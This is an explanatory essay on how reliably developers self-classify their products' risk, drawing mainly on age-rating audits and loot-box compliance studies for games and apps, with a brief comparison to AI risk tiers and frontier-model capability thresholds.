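# Can developers be trusted to self-classify the risk level of their AI systems?

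## What does it mean for a developer to classify its own product?

Self-classification means that a developer decides which risk category its product belongs in, or supplies the answers that determine the category. Games and mobile apps have been rated this way for over a decade. The developer fills in a form about content such as violence, swearing and gambling, and the answers determine the age rating. Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now leave a similar choice to the developer. The companies that build the most capable AI models also judge for themselves whether a new model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

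A developer that classifies its own product partly chooses its own duties and restrictions, because these follow from the category. On Google Play, the app store for Android phones, Google blocks minors from getting apps rated 18+ in the European Economic Area, Australia, Brazil and a few other places, according to its *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both*. Fortnite, an online game in which outside developers publish small games called islands, does not allow islands rated above Teen in North America or above 12 in Europe, under the rules in Epic Games' *IARC overview and FAQs in Fortnite Creative*. In AI law, a developer has to test and document a high-risk system and arrange for human oversight, but can skip most of that if the system falls outside the high-risk category.

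Ratings boards, the bodies that set age-rating criteria and issue or check ratings, let developers classify their own games mostly because there are too many for the boards to rate themselves. The Australian Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016) reports that the Australian Classification Board made 514 decisions on computer games in 2014–15, when hundreds of thousands of games were available online and developers submitted few of those, if any. In the one-year trial it reviews, developers rated their games through a questionnaire, which produced 496,311 ratings. PEGI, the ratings board for most of Europe, once dealt with about 1,500 games a year and now deals with about that many a day, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026).

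### Three steps

Classifying any product takes three steps. Someone declares facts about the product, a person or program applies a rule to those facts, and the resulting category has to be attached to the product people actually buy or use. A mistake at any one step can spoil the result.

"Self-classification" can give a developer different amounts of power. In some cases the developer only declares the facts about its system, and someone else writes the classification rule and applies it. In others the developer also applies the rule, or even writes it.

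### How the IARC questionnaire works

Game developers mostly just declare facts about their games. The best example is the International Age Rating Coalition's (IARC) questionnaire, which turns one set of answers into ratings for many regions. PEGI, the ESRB for North America, the USK for Germany and ClassInd for Brazil launched the coalition in 2013. Australia joined in 2015, the year Google Play began using the system. In IARC's timeline, ESRB president Patricia Vance recalls that the boards rated more games on Google's first day than the ESRB had in its entire history. IARC now counts more than 19 million games and apps and more than 3 million developers.

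Not every platform requires IARC ratings. Apple runs its own age-rating system, and Steam, a large store for PC games, shows a PEGI rating only if the publisher wants one. Roblox (2026), a platform where users build games for each other, announced in April that it would start moving to IARC ratings later in the year.

A developer can reach the questionnaire only while uploading a game to a participating store. On Google Play, the developer picks a product type, answers the questions, and then sees a summary page with the resulting ratings. A developer who thinks the ratings look wrong can retake the questionnaire. This helps a careful developer catch a mistake, but it also lets a less scrupulous one find out which answer raised the rating.

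An algorithm applies each board's criteria to the completed form and calculates a separate rating for every region. According to IARC's *FAQs*, a developer with little to declare can finish the form in a few minutes. The system issues the ratings immediately, and no board reviews the game before it goes on sale. Developers pay nothing, but the stores pay a licence fee. The store then shows each customer the rating for their region. Boards review some games afterwards and can change a rating. IARC therefore covers only digital products, because a store can correct a web page far more easily than a printed box.

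Each rating has up to three parts. The category is the age level, such as Teen or PEGI 12. A content descriptor, which Australia calls consumer advice, gives the reason for the category, such as violence or simulated gambling. Interactive elements are notices that players can, for example, talk to strangers or spend money.

### One game, several ages

In an invented phone game called *Lantern Keep*, the player swats cartoon goblins with a broom and they vanish in a puff of smoke. For two dollars, the player can open a chest that contains a random costume. Ratings boards call the chest a paid random item, and most players would call it a loot box.

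The developer first answers questions about violence. One option is violence against anything other than humans, such as fantasy creatures and robots. Ticking it brings up a question about the level of blood or gore, and the developer answers that there is none. (Epic Games gives its own developers a harder case, an alien bug that leaks purple goo, and tells them to declare mild blood.) The next questions are about purchases. Google's help text defines a digital purchase as one the player completes directly within the game, so the chest counts. The developer also declares that buyers do not know in advance which costume they will get.

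The algorithm then assigns the ratings. IARC's published criteria point to a low age for the violence almost everywhere, but the boards differ on the chest. Under ESRB's *Ratings Guide*, a random purchase gets the notice "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" but doesn't affect the age rating. Australia gives any game with paid loot boxes at least an M, which recommends it for people aged 15 and over. Under the criteria PEGI adopted in June 2026, a paid random item means a rating of 16, according to AskAboutGames' *Loot Boxes and Paid Random Items*.

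| Criteria | Goblins alone | Effect of the chest | *Lantern Keep* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB (North America) | Everyone or Everyone 10+ | A notice, no change of age | Everyone or Everyone 10+ |
| Australian Classification Board | G or PG | At least M | M |
| PEGI (most of Europe) | 7 | At least 16 | 16 |
| IARC generic (countries without a board in the system) | 7+ | None in the published criteria | 7+ |

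The developer gave one set of honest answers, but the game was rated suitable for everyone in some places and only for people 16 and over in others. Ratings of real games also vary by region, though by less. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) found *Guns of Glory* rated Everyone 10+ on the American Google Play store and 7 on the Danish one. Whether a category is correct therefore depends on whose rule is applied.

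### How each step fails

Under-rating means giving a product a lower category than the rules require, and over-rating means giving it a higher one. Either can start at any of the three steps.

The declared facts may be wrong. If the developer of *Lantern Keep* forgets to declare the chest, European parents see an age rating of 7 instead of the required 16. Developers can also declare content that their games don't contain. In the Australian trial, the developer of *Whack a Mole* declared blood and gore, but the official who played it found none. Correct answers may later become outdated. Google requires developers to retake the questionnaire when an update would change their answers. If a developer adds the chest six months after launch and doesn't retake the questionnaire, the game's rating is too low, even though every answer was true when given.

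The rule that turns a developer's answers into a category can be wrong even when the answers are accurate. Australian officials found that the questionnaire's programming sometimes turned accurate answers into a category that the Board would not have chosen. The questionnaire also did not cover adverts inside games, but the Board had to count any advert that came up during testing. An innocuous G game that happened to show an advert for a simulated gambling game therefore went up to M, and it is hard to blame the developer for that.

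Rules can also change while a product stays the same. Steininger (2026) reported in *Paid Random Items* that in October PEGI began raising the ratings of digital-only games already on sale. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) names two of the best known. PEGI (2026) planned to phase in the new criteria for games rated through IARC and to let its staff correct ratings manually in the meantime. During such a changeover, the developer of *Lantern Keep* could fully declare the game's chest and still receive a 7 rating.

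Finally, even a correct classification may never appear on the product. Xiao complained to IARC that the English version of *Castle Clash*, a game with loot boxes, lacked the random-items notice, and IARC added it. But the game had 15 separate entries on Google Play, and in February 2023 none of the others carried the notice, although people had downloaded them more than 35 million times in total.

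The line between fact and rule is less clear than this suggests. *Pokémon Go* has eggs that players hatch in incubators. Xiao reported these to IARC as loot boxes. IARC disagreed, and Xiao conceded that the case was debatable, since researchers had classed the game both ways. Three years later, PEGI moved the game to 16 in its campaign against paid random items. A developer who said in 2023 that the game had no loot boxes would have been making a reasonable judgement about what the term means.

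It helps to separate honest errors from false declarations. A developer who makes an honest error believes the answer but has misread the question, forgotten a feature or judged a borderline case differently from the board, while one who makes a false declaration knows the answer is untrue. Both can produce the same wrong rating, and a board that compares the game with the answers will see only that they do not match. Australian officials tried to find out more by writing to developers whose ratings they had changed, but few replied. The stores do not wait for an explanation. Epic Games can reject an island for inaccurate answers whether or not the inaccuracy was deliberate, and repeat offenders risk losing the right to publish.

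### The two counterparts in AI

Legal risk tiers are the closer parallel. A risk tier is a legal category of AI system that determines which duties apply. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists areas such as hiring in which it treats certain systems as high-risk. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, determines whether its product falls in a listed area. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, the provider can also conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider therefore both declares what the system does and applies the legal test. This process has no equivalent of the IARC algorithm, which a game developer can give bad answers but cannot alter.

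Capability thresholds give the developer even more power. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The developer usually writes the threshold itself. It also tests the model, compares the results with the threshold, and reports the outcome in a system card, the document on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies a release. A third-party evaluation, a test by an outside body, may supply some of the facts, but the developer generally still decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The facts are also harder to establish. The developer of *Lantern Keep* knows whether the goblins bleed because its own staff drew them, while a company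 that trains a frontier model has to find out by experiment what the model can do, and the experiment may miss something.

### Measuring whether developers get it right

Deciding whether a developer chose the wrong category requires a reference standard, meaning an independent judgement to compare with the developer's result. The Australian trial used the Classification Board's judgement. An official downloaded each game, played it and recommended a rating, and the Board's director accepted the recommendation or substituted another. This is about as good as a reference standard gets for games, but it is still a matter of opinion. The department noted that many Board decisions are not unanimous and that members reach them by compromise or majority. Some apparent developer errors will therefore be disagreements that would also arise between two Board members.

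How the checkers pick the products matters just as much. In a random audit, they pick products by chance, so the result holds for all products within a margin of error. The Australian officials audited 432 games this way. They drew roughly equal numbers from each age category, because a simple draw would have included very few games from the rare ones, and then weighted the results by each category's share of all ratings. The weighting can make a large difference. Suppose that 90% of games are rated G and 10% are rated R 18+ (adults only), and that 5% of the G ratings and 50% of the R 18+ ratings are wrong. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 27.5%. The true rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%.

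In a targeted check, by contrast, the checkers pick products they already have reason to doubt, perhaps after a complaint or a news story. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In January 2016 the press reported that a game called *Survival Island: Australia Story* involved killing Indigenous Australians. Google removed it before officials could get a copy, so the officials audited the 29 other games available from the same developer. They lowered five of the ratings and left the rest unchanged. This result covers only one developer caught up in a scandal, and the department rightly excluded it, along with every other targeted check, from its estimate of how accurate the ratings were overall.

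## How often are self-declared game and app ratings wrong?

About one self-declared game rating in five puts the game in the wrong category, going by the Australian trial of 2015–16. This is the best estimate because the Australian officials picked games at random and then played them, which none of the other researchers discussed below did. The others published figures between 9% and 28%, which aren't comparable because they measure different things. Some researchers compared an app's rating with its rating in another store or country, and others used software to judge the ratings.

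### What the Australian audit found

The IARC questionnaire put games in the same category as the Classification Board about 81% of the time, according to weighted results from 432 random audits reported by the Department of Communications and the Arts. The test was strict because it counted a rating one category too high as wrong, just like a rating three categories too high.

The sample was small, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. A simple random sample of 432 games would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. But this sample was split evenly between five categories, with only about 86 games in each, and the weighted result depends mostly on the most common category. If almost every game in the stores had the same rating, the margin would rise to about 8 points. On that cautious assumption, between 11% and 27% of the ratings were wrong.

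The department mainly reported that developers were too careful. The developer of *Train War Sniper 3D* declared a high level of blood and gore and got an R 18+, but the Board found only moderate violence and rated it M. The questionnaire gave *Sherlock Criminal Case 1* a rating of Refused Classification, which amounts to a ban in Australia. After a complaint, the Board reviewed the game and rated it PG. The audits found only three cases in which a developer had left out content that would have raised the rating. The department called this "an excellent outcome" because undeclared content had been one of its main worries before the trial.

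Those three omissions don't account for every under-rated game, though. G is Australia's lowest category, so every error among the G-rated games was an under-rating. Most of these errors came from adverts that the questionnaire ignored, but a child playing a G-rated game could still see a casino advert. If G was the most common rating, as seems likely, these errors also counted heavily towards the final figure. Under-ratings could then make up a sizeable part of the 19%, even though over-rating was the usual problem in the higher categories.

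Developers and the questionnaire did much worse on content descriptors. The Board changed the consumer advice in about two thirds of the random audits where it agreed with the category. Combined with the 81% agreement on category, this means only about a quarter of games received both the category and the advice the Board would have chosen.

That is a harsh way to score the system, because the questionnaire could produce about 43 descriptors, while the Board was free to write something more specific, such as "fantasy violence". Most of the changes were such refinements, and the department found the original advice grossly wrong or misleading in only a small minority of cases. It left consumer advice out of its accuracy figure because the law gives no guidance on how to word it.

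Descriptors can go wrong in more serious ways. The Classification Board (2020) complained to a government review about a separate tool that Netflix uses to rate films in Australia. The tool gave the comedy special *Dave Chappelle: Sticks and Stones* an R 18+, one category above the Board's MA 15+. Its ratings for individual elements were further off. It found no violence where the Board found enough for an M, and it rated the sexual content PG where the Board rated it MA 15+. A parent who relied on these details would not have known about the violence or how strong the sexual content was.

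### Why complaints are a poor guide

The department also took the low numbers of complaints and requests for rating checks as signs of satisfaction. There were nearly half a million ratings during the trial, and the public made five complaints about the questionnaire's decisions, while developers asked for 13 rating checks.

The audit suggests that almost nobody who comes across a wrong rating reports it. If 19% of the ratings were wrong, about 94,000 games had the wrong category, and the public complained about five. To complain, a parent would have to notice the problem, know the Australian criteria well enough to be sure, and find out where to write. In the department's survey, only 19% of people had heard of the tool. The Classification Board later called the number of complaints "artificially low" and said the government's website did not properly tell people where to send them.

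### How far to trust the 81%

The audit has weaknesses. The published procedure doesn't include hiding the original rating from the official playing the game, and knowing that rating may have made some officials more likely to agree with it in borderline cases. The same branch of the department ran the trial and evaluated it, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Officials had planned to compare their results with audits by the other boards in the coalition, but they could not get the data.

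The figure is also an average over games, not players, so a wrong rating on a puzzle game with ten downloads counts as much as one on a worldwide hit. Officials checked one hit, *Clash of Clans*, because so many people played it, and lowered its rating from M to PG. That check was targeted, so it did not count towards the 81%.

Finally, the result is ten years old. The communications minister approved the questionnaire for ongoing use after the trial, according to Australian Classification's *IARC classification tool approved*, and the coalition was already planning changes to its questions and programming. Some of the errors that the officials found may have been fixed since, and new ones may have appeared because the criteria have also changed.

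### Comparing one store with another

Comparing each game's ratings in two stores is faster than playing hundreds of games. *Is This App Safe for Children?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2013) did this for Google Play and Apple's App Store.

Google Play did not use IARC then, so Android developers picked one of four levels themselves, from Everyone to High Maturity, and Google rarely checked the choice unless users complained. Apple asked developers which kinds of content their apps contained and how intense it was, and its staff reviewed each app before release. Chen and colleagues therefore treated Apple's ratings as correct. They collected 5,059 Android games in the autumn of 2012 and found 1,464 of them in Apple's store. Of these, 265 (18.1%) were rated higher on Android than by Apple, and 142 (9.7%) were rated lower.

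About four fifths of the over-rated games and three quarters of the under-rated ones were off by only one level. Four games had the highest rating on Android, High Maturity, and the lowest at Apple, 4+. Some developers seem to have misunderstood what an age rating means. Chen and colleagues describe a chess game rated Medium Maturity, perhaps because its developer thought that children under 12 wouldn't be able to play it.

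However, Apple's ratings are a shaky reference standard, partly because they start from the developer's own answers. If a developer hid something from both stores and Apple's reviewer missed it, the two ratings would agree and the game would count as correctly rated. Apple also broke its written policy, which put frequent horror themes at 17+, by rating such apps 12+ in practice. Chen and colleagues noticed this and used Apple's actual practice as their baseline, which is sensible for comparing two stores but less helpful to a parent who has read the policy.

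The two stores' rules also differed. Google raised the rating of apps that let users chat or that shared their location, and Apple did not. Google put frequent simulated gambling in its highest level, while Apple rated it 12+. Chen and colleagues write that they had to exclude games affected by such differences. But their percentages still cover all 1,464 matched games, and they list simulated gambling among the main reasons for over-rating. Part of the 18.1% probably reflects the stores' different rules rather than rating errors.

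The safest reading is that the two stores' ratings differed for 27.8% of the games. If both stores had used the same rules, at least one rating would have been wrong each time, but the comparison could not show which.

App stores still rate the same game differently. Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2026) found in *QwenSafe* that *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R 18+ on Google Play in Australia and 15+ in Apple's Australian store. Google's listing gives simulated gambling and in-game purchases as the reasons, while Apple's lists sexual content, alcohol and tobacco, and several other things. The developer had filled in a different questionnaire for each store.

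### AI companion apps

The disagreement between the stores is most one-sided for AI companion apps, which are chatbots that play a lasting character such as a friend or girlfriend. Deepsee, a company that checks the quality of advertising space, collected store data on 4,346 of them in 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports that 60% had a rating open to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower at Apple. Of the 306 apps Deepsee found in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ at Apple, and only four were open to minors at Apple but not on Google Play. Character.AI, which has 50 million downloads on Google Play, is rated Teen there and 17+ at Apple.

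Careless mistakes would fall in both directions, so carelessness would not produce a split of 106 to four. But the stores ask different questions and apply different criteria, so a developer could answer both sets honestly and still get two different ratings. Google Play has not always been the laxer store, as Chen and colleagues had found Android ratings more often too high than too low.

Deepsee's count is weak evidence of how often the ratings are wrong. Deepsee worked only from ratings, titles and store descriptions, and had no independent judgement of what any app's rating should have been. It also has a commercial reason to find a problem, because it sells a service that flags these apps to advertisers as risky. Some individual cases are much stronger evidence. For example, an app called *Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI* was rated Everyone, which is hard to justify under any rating rules.

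Deepsee also found that 252 of the apps in Apple's store had changed rating. Of these, 132 had moved to a lower rating, including 57 that dropped straight from 17+ to 4+. If the content of those 57 apps didn't change, either the old or the new rating of each app was badly wrong. The store data can't rule out that some developers removed adult content first.

### Letting software look for mistakes

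Another approach is to train software to predict an app's rating from its store page, then examine the apps whose developers chose a different one. Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications*, built a classifier that predicts a game's Australian rating category from its description, icon and screenshots. They trained it on 16,000 games, mostly popular ones, using the developers' own ratings as the correct answers. They assumed that popular games get enough attention for most of their ratings to be right.

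They then tried the classifier on about 10,000 other games. Its rating matched the developer's for 53% of them, which is better than guessing among five categories but not accurate enough to treat every mismatch as a developer's error. So the researchers checked by hand 350 of the worst mismatches, where the classifier's rating was at least two categories above the developer's, such as an M for a game rated G. They judged 62 of these games (17.7%) to be likely violations, including some gambling and shooting games rated G.

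The check covered only the games that a classifier flagged as most likely to be misrated. The 17.7% is the share of those games that were in fact misrated, so it is weak evidence about games in general.

The 62 games are about 0.6% of the 10,000 that the classifier examined, which gives a rough minimum for the share of under-rated games. If the researchers judged those 62 correctly, the real share must be higher, because they did not look for games rated only one category too low, and the classifier could not catch games whose screenshots look innocent. How much higher is unknown. The researchers also added extra games from the two highest categories, so the 10,000 were not a random sample.

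Later changes in the store give the researchers' judgement some outside support. By the time they wrote the paper, 20 of the 62 games had received a higher rating and another 14 had disappeared from the store. The higher ratings are better evidence than the removals, although a rating may have risen because the developer added new content.

The disappearances are harder to interpret. Denipitiyage and colleagues looked up 15,985 apps again nine months after first collecting them. Of the apps that the classifier had flagged as under-rated, 45.7% were gone, compared with 29.1% of the apps whose ratings matched the classifier's. The researchers take this as a sign that Google was removing apps that broke its rules. But developers also withdraw their own apps, and 39.1% of the apps that the classifier had flagged as looking more innocent than their ratings were gone too. Apps with unusual store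 pages may be more likely to disappear, whatever their rating.

The same team examined 2,172 apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Google introduced the badge in 2020 for children's apps that teachers and other specialists have reviewed, partly for age suitability. The classifier flagged 10.4% of the apps as under-rated, nearly always because it predicted PG for an app rated G. The researchers checked some of these by hand and found nine they considered unsuitable for children, mostly because of violence, horror or online play with other people.

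The nine apps show that expert review misses some mistakes, but they are too few, and came from too selective a check, to show how many. The 10.4% figure mostly reflects one-category disagreements, where a classifier with 53% accuracy deserves the least trust.

### A detector that misses half

In *QwenSafe*, three of the researchers behind the Android study examined content descriptors, rather than categories, in Apple's store. They adapted an open AI model to decide which of Apple's 12 descriptors applied to an app, based on its description and screenshots. When they ran it on 981 popular apps from every age rating, it found at least one undeclared descriptor in 9.37%, or about 92 apps.

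This figure could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the detector misses a lot of content. When developers had declared a descriptor, the detector found it only 51% of the time on average, and only 25% of the time for real-money gambling. If it misses undeclared content as often, it has also missed many undeclared descriptors.

But the detector may also raise false alarms. It makes 12 separate decisions about each app, and a single mistaken "yes" is enough to put an app among the 92. Suppose it wrongly detects an absent descriptor just 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm per app is then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, so the detector could flag this many apps even if every developer had been honest. Denipitiyage and colleagues show convincing examples, but too few to establish how many of the 92 are real.

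A missing descriptor doesn't always mean the age rating is wrong. An app already rated 17+, the highest level when the researchers collected their data, could not have been rated higher. The most important cases are 21 apps rated 4+, the level Apple reserves for apps with no objectionable content. If the detector was right about those apps, their ratings were too low.

Both detectors learned what each rating looks like from developers' own declarations, so they can find only the developers who stand out from the rest. If most developers forget to declare mild swearing, the detectors will learn that mild swearing is normal in an app that declares none, and they won't flag it as a mistake.

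### Comparing one country with another

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!*, compared the ratings that Google Play showed customers in Australia, France, Germany, the UK and the US for 9,453 apps. They treated each rating as an age band. Germany's 6+, for example, covers ages 6 to 11 because the next category starts at 12. They counted an app as inconsistent if two rating boards' bands for it did not overlap. They found that 19.25% of the apps were inconsistent, although a summary box in the paper gives 21.69%.

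This measures disagreement between boards, which can rate the same game differently without either being wrong. Separate boards exist partly because Germans and Americans worry about different things. The invented game *Lantern Keep*, with a PEGI rating of 16 and a generic rating of 7+, would count as inconsistent even though both ratings are correct.

A false answer can even make a game look more consistent on this measure. If the developer of *Lantern Keep* hid the chest, PEGI's rating would fall to 7 and match the generic one. The game would look consistent, but European parents would have the wrong rating. Because one set of answers produces all the ratings, a false answer can affect the ratings in every country without making them disagree.

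Large gaps between rating boards are still worth checking. Sun and colleagues found a plant identification app, with over a million installs, that PEGI rated suitable for three-year-olds, while its rating was 12 and over in Germany and 17 and over in the US. The only reason given was drug use. When the researchers opened the app, the only drugs they found were for treating sick plants. The developer had probably ticked a box about drugs, and some boards treat that answer far more severely than others. In this case the disagreement did point to a mistake, which was that the app had been rated too strictly.

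### What range of error does this support?

Only the Australian audit estimates how often a self-declared category is wrong across a whole population of games. The other figures give limits, warnings or individual cases.

| Evidence | Result | What it estimates | What it does not estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Communications and the Arts | 81% in the same category as the Board | Share of Australian IARC game ratings that were right in 2015–16 | Accuracy today, or accuracy weighted by players |
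| Chen and colleagues | 18.1% higher on Android than at Apple, 9.7% lower | Disagreement between two stores in 2012 | Which store was right, or how IARC performs |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues, Android | 62 of 350 flagged games judged likely violations | How often the classifier's strongest suspicions held up | Share of all games that are under-rated |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues, Apple | 9.37% of 981 apps flagged | Share of popular apps in which a detector saw undeclared content | Share that really had undeclared content, or the wrong age rating |
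| Sun and colleagues | 19.25% inconsistent | Disagreement between boards about the same app | Errors by developers |
| PPC Land on Deepsee | 106 of 306 apps open to minors on Google Play but 17+ at Apple | Disagreement between two stores about AI companion apps | Which rating was correct |

Roughly 10% to 30% is a defensible estimate for the share of self-declared ratings that are in the wrong category, whether too high or too low. The audit supports most of that range. Chen and colleagues' total of 27.8% falls near the top, but it is for a different rating system.

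Under-rating matters more to parents, but there is less evidence on it. The hand-checked Android games suggest a minimum rate of just under 1%, while the comparison with Apple suggests a rate closer to 10%. The true rate could be higher still if adverts count as part of the game, as the Australian Board counted them. Results for particular kinds of content can also be much worse than the average across all games, and studies of loot boxes report widespread failures to follow the rules.

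## Are the errors honest mistakes, or do they follow commercial interest?

Most wrong ratings look like honest mistakes, because developers usually rate too strictly, which does little for their sales. Loot boxes are the main exception. Declaring one can raise a game's age rating or put off a parent, and the developers of many top-earning games don't declare theirs. But unclear rules explain part of this, and a missing declaration doesn't prove that anyone lied.

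### How developers get confused

In the 2013 comparison of Android and Apple ratings, over-rating was almost twice as common as under-rating. Chen and colleagues found many over-rated puzzle games, including the chess game, as well as over-rated games about putting on make-up, baking cakes and running a business. They concluded that some developers took "maturity" to mean how capable a player had to be. Other developers seemed unsure where a category began, for example whether hunting counts as violence or a nightclub is a suggestive theme. When in doubt, they tended to pick the higher rating. These explanations are plausible guesses, because the researchers inferred them from the games and did not ask the developers.

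The Australian officials had better evidence, since they could compare each developer's answers with the game itself. The Department of Communications and the Arts reported that developers tended to tick the box for blood and gore when a game showed only a few spots of blood. It suspected that language and culture also played a part, since Google Play offers the questionnaire in several languages and people in different countries have different ideas of what counts as strong violence or nudity. Some developers may have declared adverts that didn't appear while the official was playing. Other errors came from the questionnaire's own logic, so developers could not have prevented them.

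The clearest sign of confusion is that some developers got their own games banned, which is hard to explain by commercial interest. A large number of games were refused classification because of their developers' answers to the questionnaire, and the department thought many of these developers had declared too much.

Milder over-rating is less clear evidence that the errors are honest. As Xiao notes, Google warns developers that it may remove an app if they misrepresent its content. In practice, a developer risks more by hiding blood than by declaring too much of it. If the game is not for young children anyway, over-declaring does the developer little harm and helps protect against removal, so it may also serve a commercial interest.

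Chen and colleagues also found a hint of self-interest among the under-rated games. Under-rating was more common among popular free games, and when users of Web of Trust, a service for rating websites, distrusted the developer's site. Both links were weak, and users may have distrusted a site because of the same adult content that the developer had failed to declare, in which case their distrust is little evidence of the developer's motive.

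### The missing loot box notice

ESRB and PEGI introduced the random-items notice for loot boxes in April 2020, and IARC brought it to Google Play in February 2022. In January 2023, Xiao randomly selected 100 games from a list of 173 that earlier researchers had found to contain loot boxes. Most were high-earning games. Only 29 had the notice. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in every one.

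IARC disputed the apparent failure rate of 71%. It told Xiao that only games submitted for rating after February 2022 needed the notice. Of the 84 unlabelled games he eventually reported, it accepted that three should already have had the notice. On IARC's reading, most of the gap came from the rule, because the other developers had filled in the form before the notice existed on Google Play and nobody had made them fill it in again.

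Xiao was not persuaded, because IARC had not publicised the cut-off and parents could not have known about it. All 29 games with the notice were also older than the cut-off, which shows that their developers could add it. The games had also all received updates since February 2022, and IARC could have used any of these updates to ask about loot boxes. He then found 11 newer games without the notice, including *Diablo Immortal*, whose loot boxes had been in the news. IARC replied that developers had submitted many of these games before the cut-off, which outsiders cannot check.

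These are good arguments against IARC's rule, but they don't show much about the developers' motives. A developer who did nothing broke no rule that IARC recognised and gained little. The notice didn't affect a game's age rating at the time, and Google showed it only to customers who clicked through. Inertia could explain most of the missing notices.

Some developers may also have disagreed about what the notice covers. Xiao counted social casino games, in which players pay to gamble for virtual money, and only two of the 13 in his sample had the notice. IARC generally accepted his view and labelled such games once he reported them. But its reviewers rejected his reports on five of the 84 games. In one case they looked at the wrong game, and in three others Xiao argues they missed obvious loot boxes even though he had sent screenshots.

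### When Australia made the higher rating compulsory

Declaring a loot box has mattered more in Australia since 22 September 2024, when the law began requiring a rating of at least M for games with loot boxes and R 18+ for games with simulated gambling. A year later, Marcus Carter of the University of Sydney, Xiao and three colleagues checked the 100 top-earning mobile games in each of the two main stores. In their summary for Pearls and Irritations, *Loot boxes are still rife in kids’ mobile games*, they report that 20% on Apple's store and 48% on Google Play had a lower rating than the law required.

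Those percentages cover all 100 games, including any without loot boxes or gambling, so the failure rate among games the rule affects must be higher. In Britain, just over 80 of the 100 top-earning iPhone games contain loot boxes. If the Australian share is similar, nearly 60% of the affected games on Google Play had the wrong rating.

The new minimums apply to games released after the start date, and to older games once the developer adds or alters loot boxes. Carter's team counted a game only if its developer had updated it after that date. This filter is sensible but a little too broad, because an update that only fixes a crash leaves the old rating valid. Top-earning games often get new loot boxes, so the filter probably included few games by mistake.

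The law was also easy to misunderstand. The communications minister had said that the changes would "not apply retrospectively", and a company that had heard only this could honestly have believed that its old game was exempt. In *Consultation Response* (May 2024), Xiao pointed out that the changes would still reach most popular older games, because adding a loot box to a game rated below M cancels its classification. Officials told him he was probably right about updates but insisted that the measure was not retroactive. He asked the government to warn companies in good time.

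The difference between the stores is also evidence against greed as the sole explanation. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) notes that the two stores' lists of top-earning games overlap heavily. If this holds in Australia, many of the same companies made errors more than twice as often on Google Play as on Apple's store. Their motive was much the same on both, so the stores' different forms and rating systems probably explain most of the gap.

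### Does a legal duty make developers more honest?

Apple requires any game with loot boxes to publish the odds of winning each type of item. Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023), in *What are the odds?*, found odds in only 48 (64.0%) of 75 top-earning iPhone games with loot boxes in the UK. In China, where the law requires companies to publish the odds, an earlier count found them in 95.6% of 91 games.

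This comparison doesn't clearly show that companies obey laws and ignore store rules, because Apple's rule applied in China as well, so the Chinese figure reflects both. The researchers also looked at 35 games with loot boxes sold in both countries. In each country, 33 of them (94.3%) published their odds. Chinese law may have forced these companies to build the feature, which they then left in place elsewhere. Or the companies that enter the Chinese market may be more careful to begin with. In either case, publishing the odds can't have cost them enough British sales to make removing the odds worthwhile.

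Where companies put the odds is stronger evidence of motive. Only one of the 75 British games showed them automatically on the purchase screen. In *8 Ball Pool*, players had to open the settings menu, scroll to the bottom and press a button for "Mini Games Information" to find them. A misunderstanding of Apple's rule is unlikely to explain that placement.

A law also does little if nobody enforces it. Belgium began treating paid loot boxes as illegal gambling in 2018, but Xiao and Lund report that 82 of the country's 100 top-earning iPhone games still sold them in mid-2022.

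Xiao and Lund tested the British games industry's promise to regulate itself. The trade body Ukie published loot box principles in 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. After the deadline, only 23.5% of top-earning iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed them on their store pages, and only 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found. (This test is stricter than the one behind the 64%, so the two figures don't show a decline.) None of the games asked for parental consent before letting a 17-year-old buy a loot box.

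According to mobilegamer.biz, Ukie has questioned the motives and methods behind this research. Before the study began, it objected that the consent test did not account for the parental controls built into Apple's phones. That is a fair criticism of the consent result, but it doesn't affect the other two figures. Xiao, who openly favours stricter regulation, worked on every loot box study discussed here, but he publishes his data and screenshots, so others can check his counts.

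### When does under-declaring pay?

Suppose a developer gains g from a lower rating. There is a chance p that someone catches the false answer. If that happens, the developer pays a fine F and suffers a further loss L, for example because the store removes the game. A developer who cares only about money will under-declare if

g > p(F + L).

The maximum Australian penalty for mislabelling a game is about A$6,000, according to the University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025). Nobody knows the chance of detection, but if it were 1%, the expected fine would be A$60. With no further loss, under-declaring would then be profitable for any game that gained more than A$60 from a lower rating. The university adds that many top games earn millions of dollars a day. A game that takes A$1 million a day earns A$6,000 in about nine minutes.

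The expected cost of under-declaring changes as follows with other assumptions:

| Chance of detection | No further loss | Further loss of A$100,000 | Further loss of A$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A$60 | A$1,060 | A$10,060 |
| 10% | A$600 | A$10,600 | A$100,600 |
| 50% | A$3,000 | A$53,000 | A$503,000 |

More checking does little on its own, because even if officials caught every offender, each would be fined only A$6,000. The threat of removal matters much more, because the developer of a top game would lose a lot of sales. If removal would cost a developer A$1 million, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it unless it gains more than about A$100,000 by offending.

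Correction is a much weaker threat. The developer gets the rating that an honest answer would have produced and keeps any extra sales made in the meantime, so L is close to zero if a board only corrects the rating.

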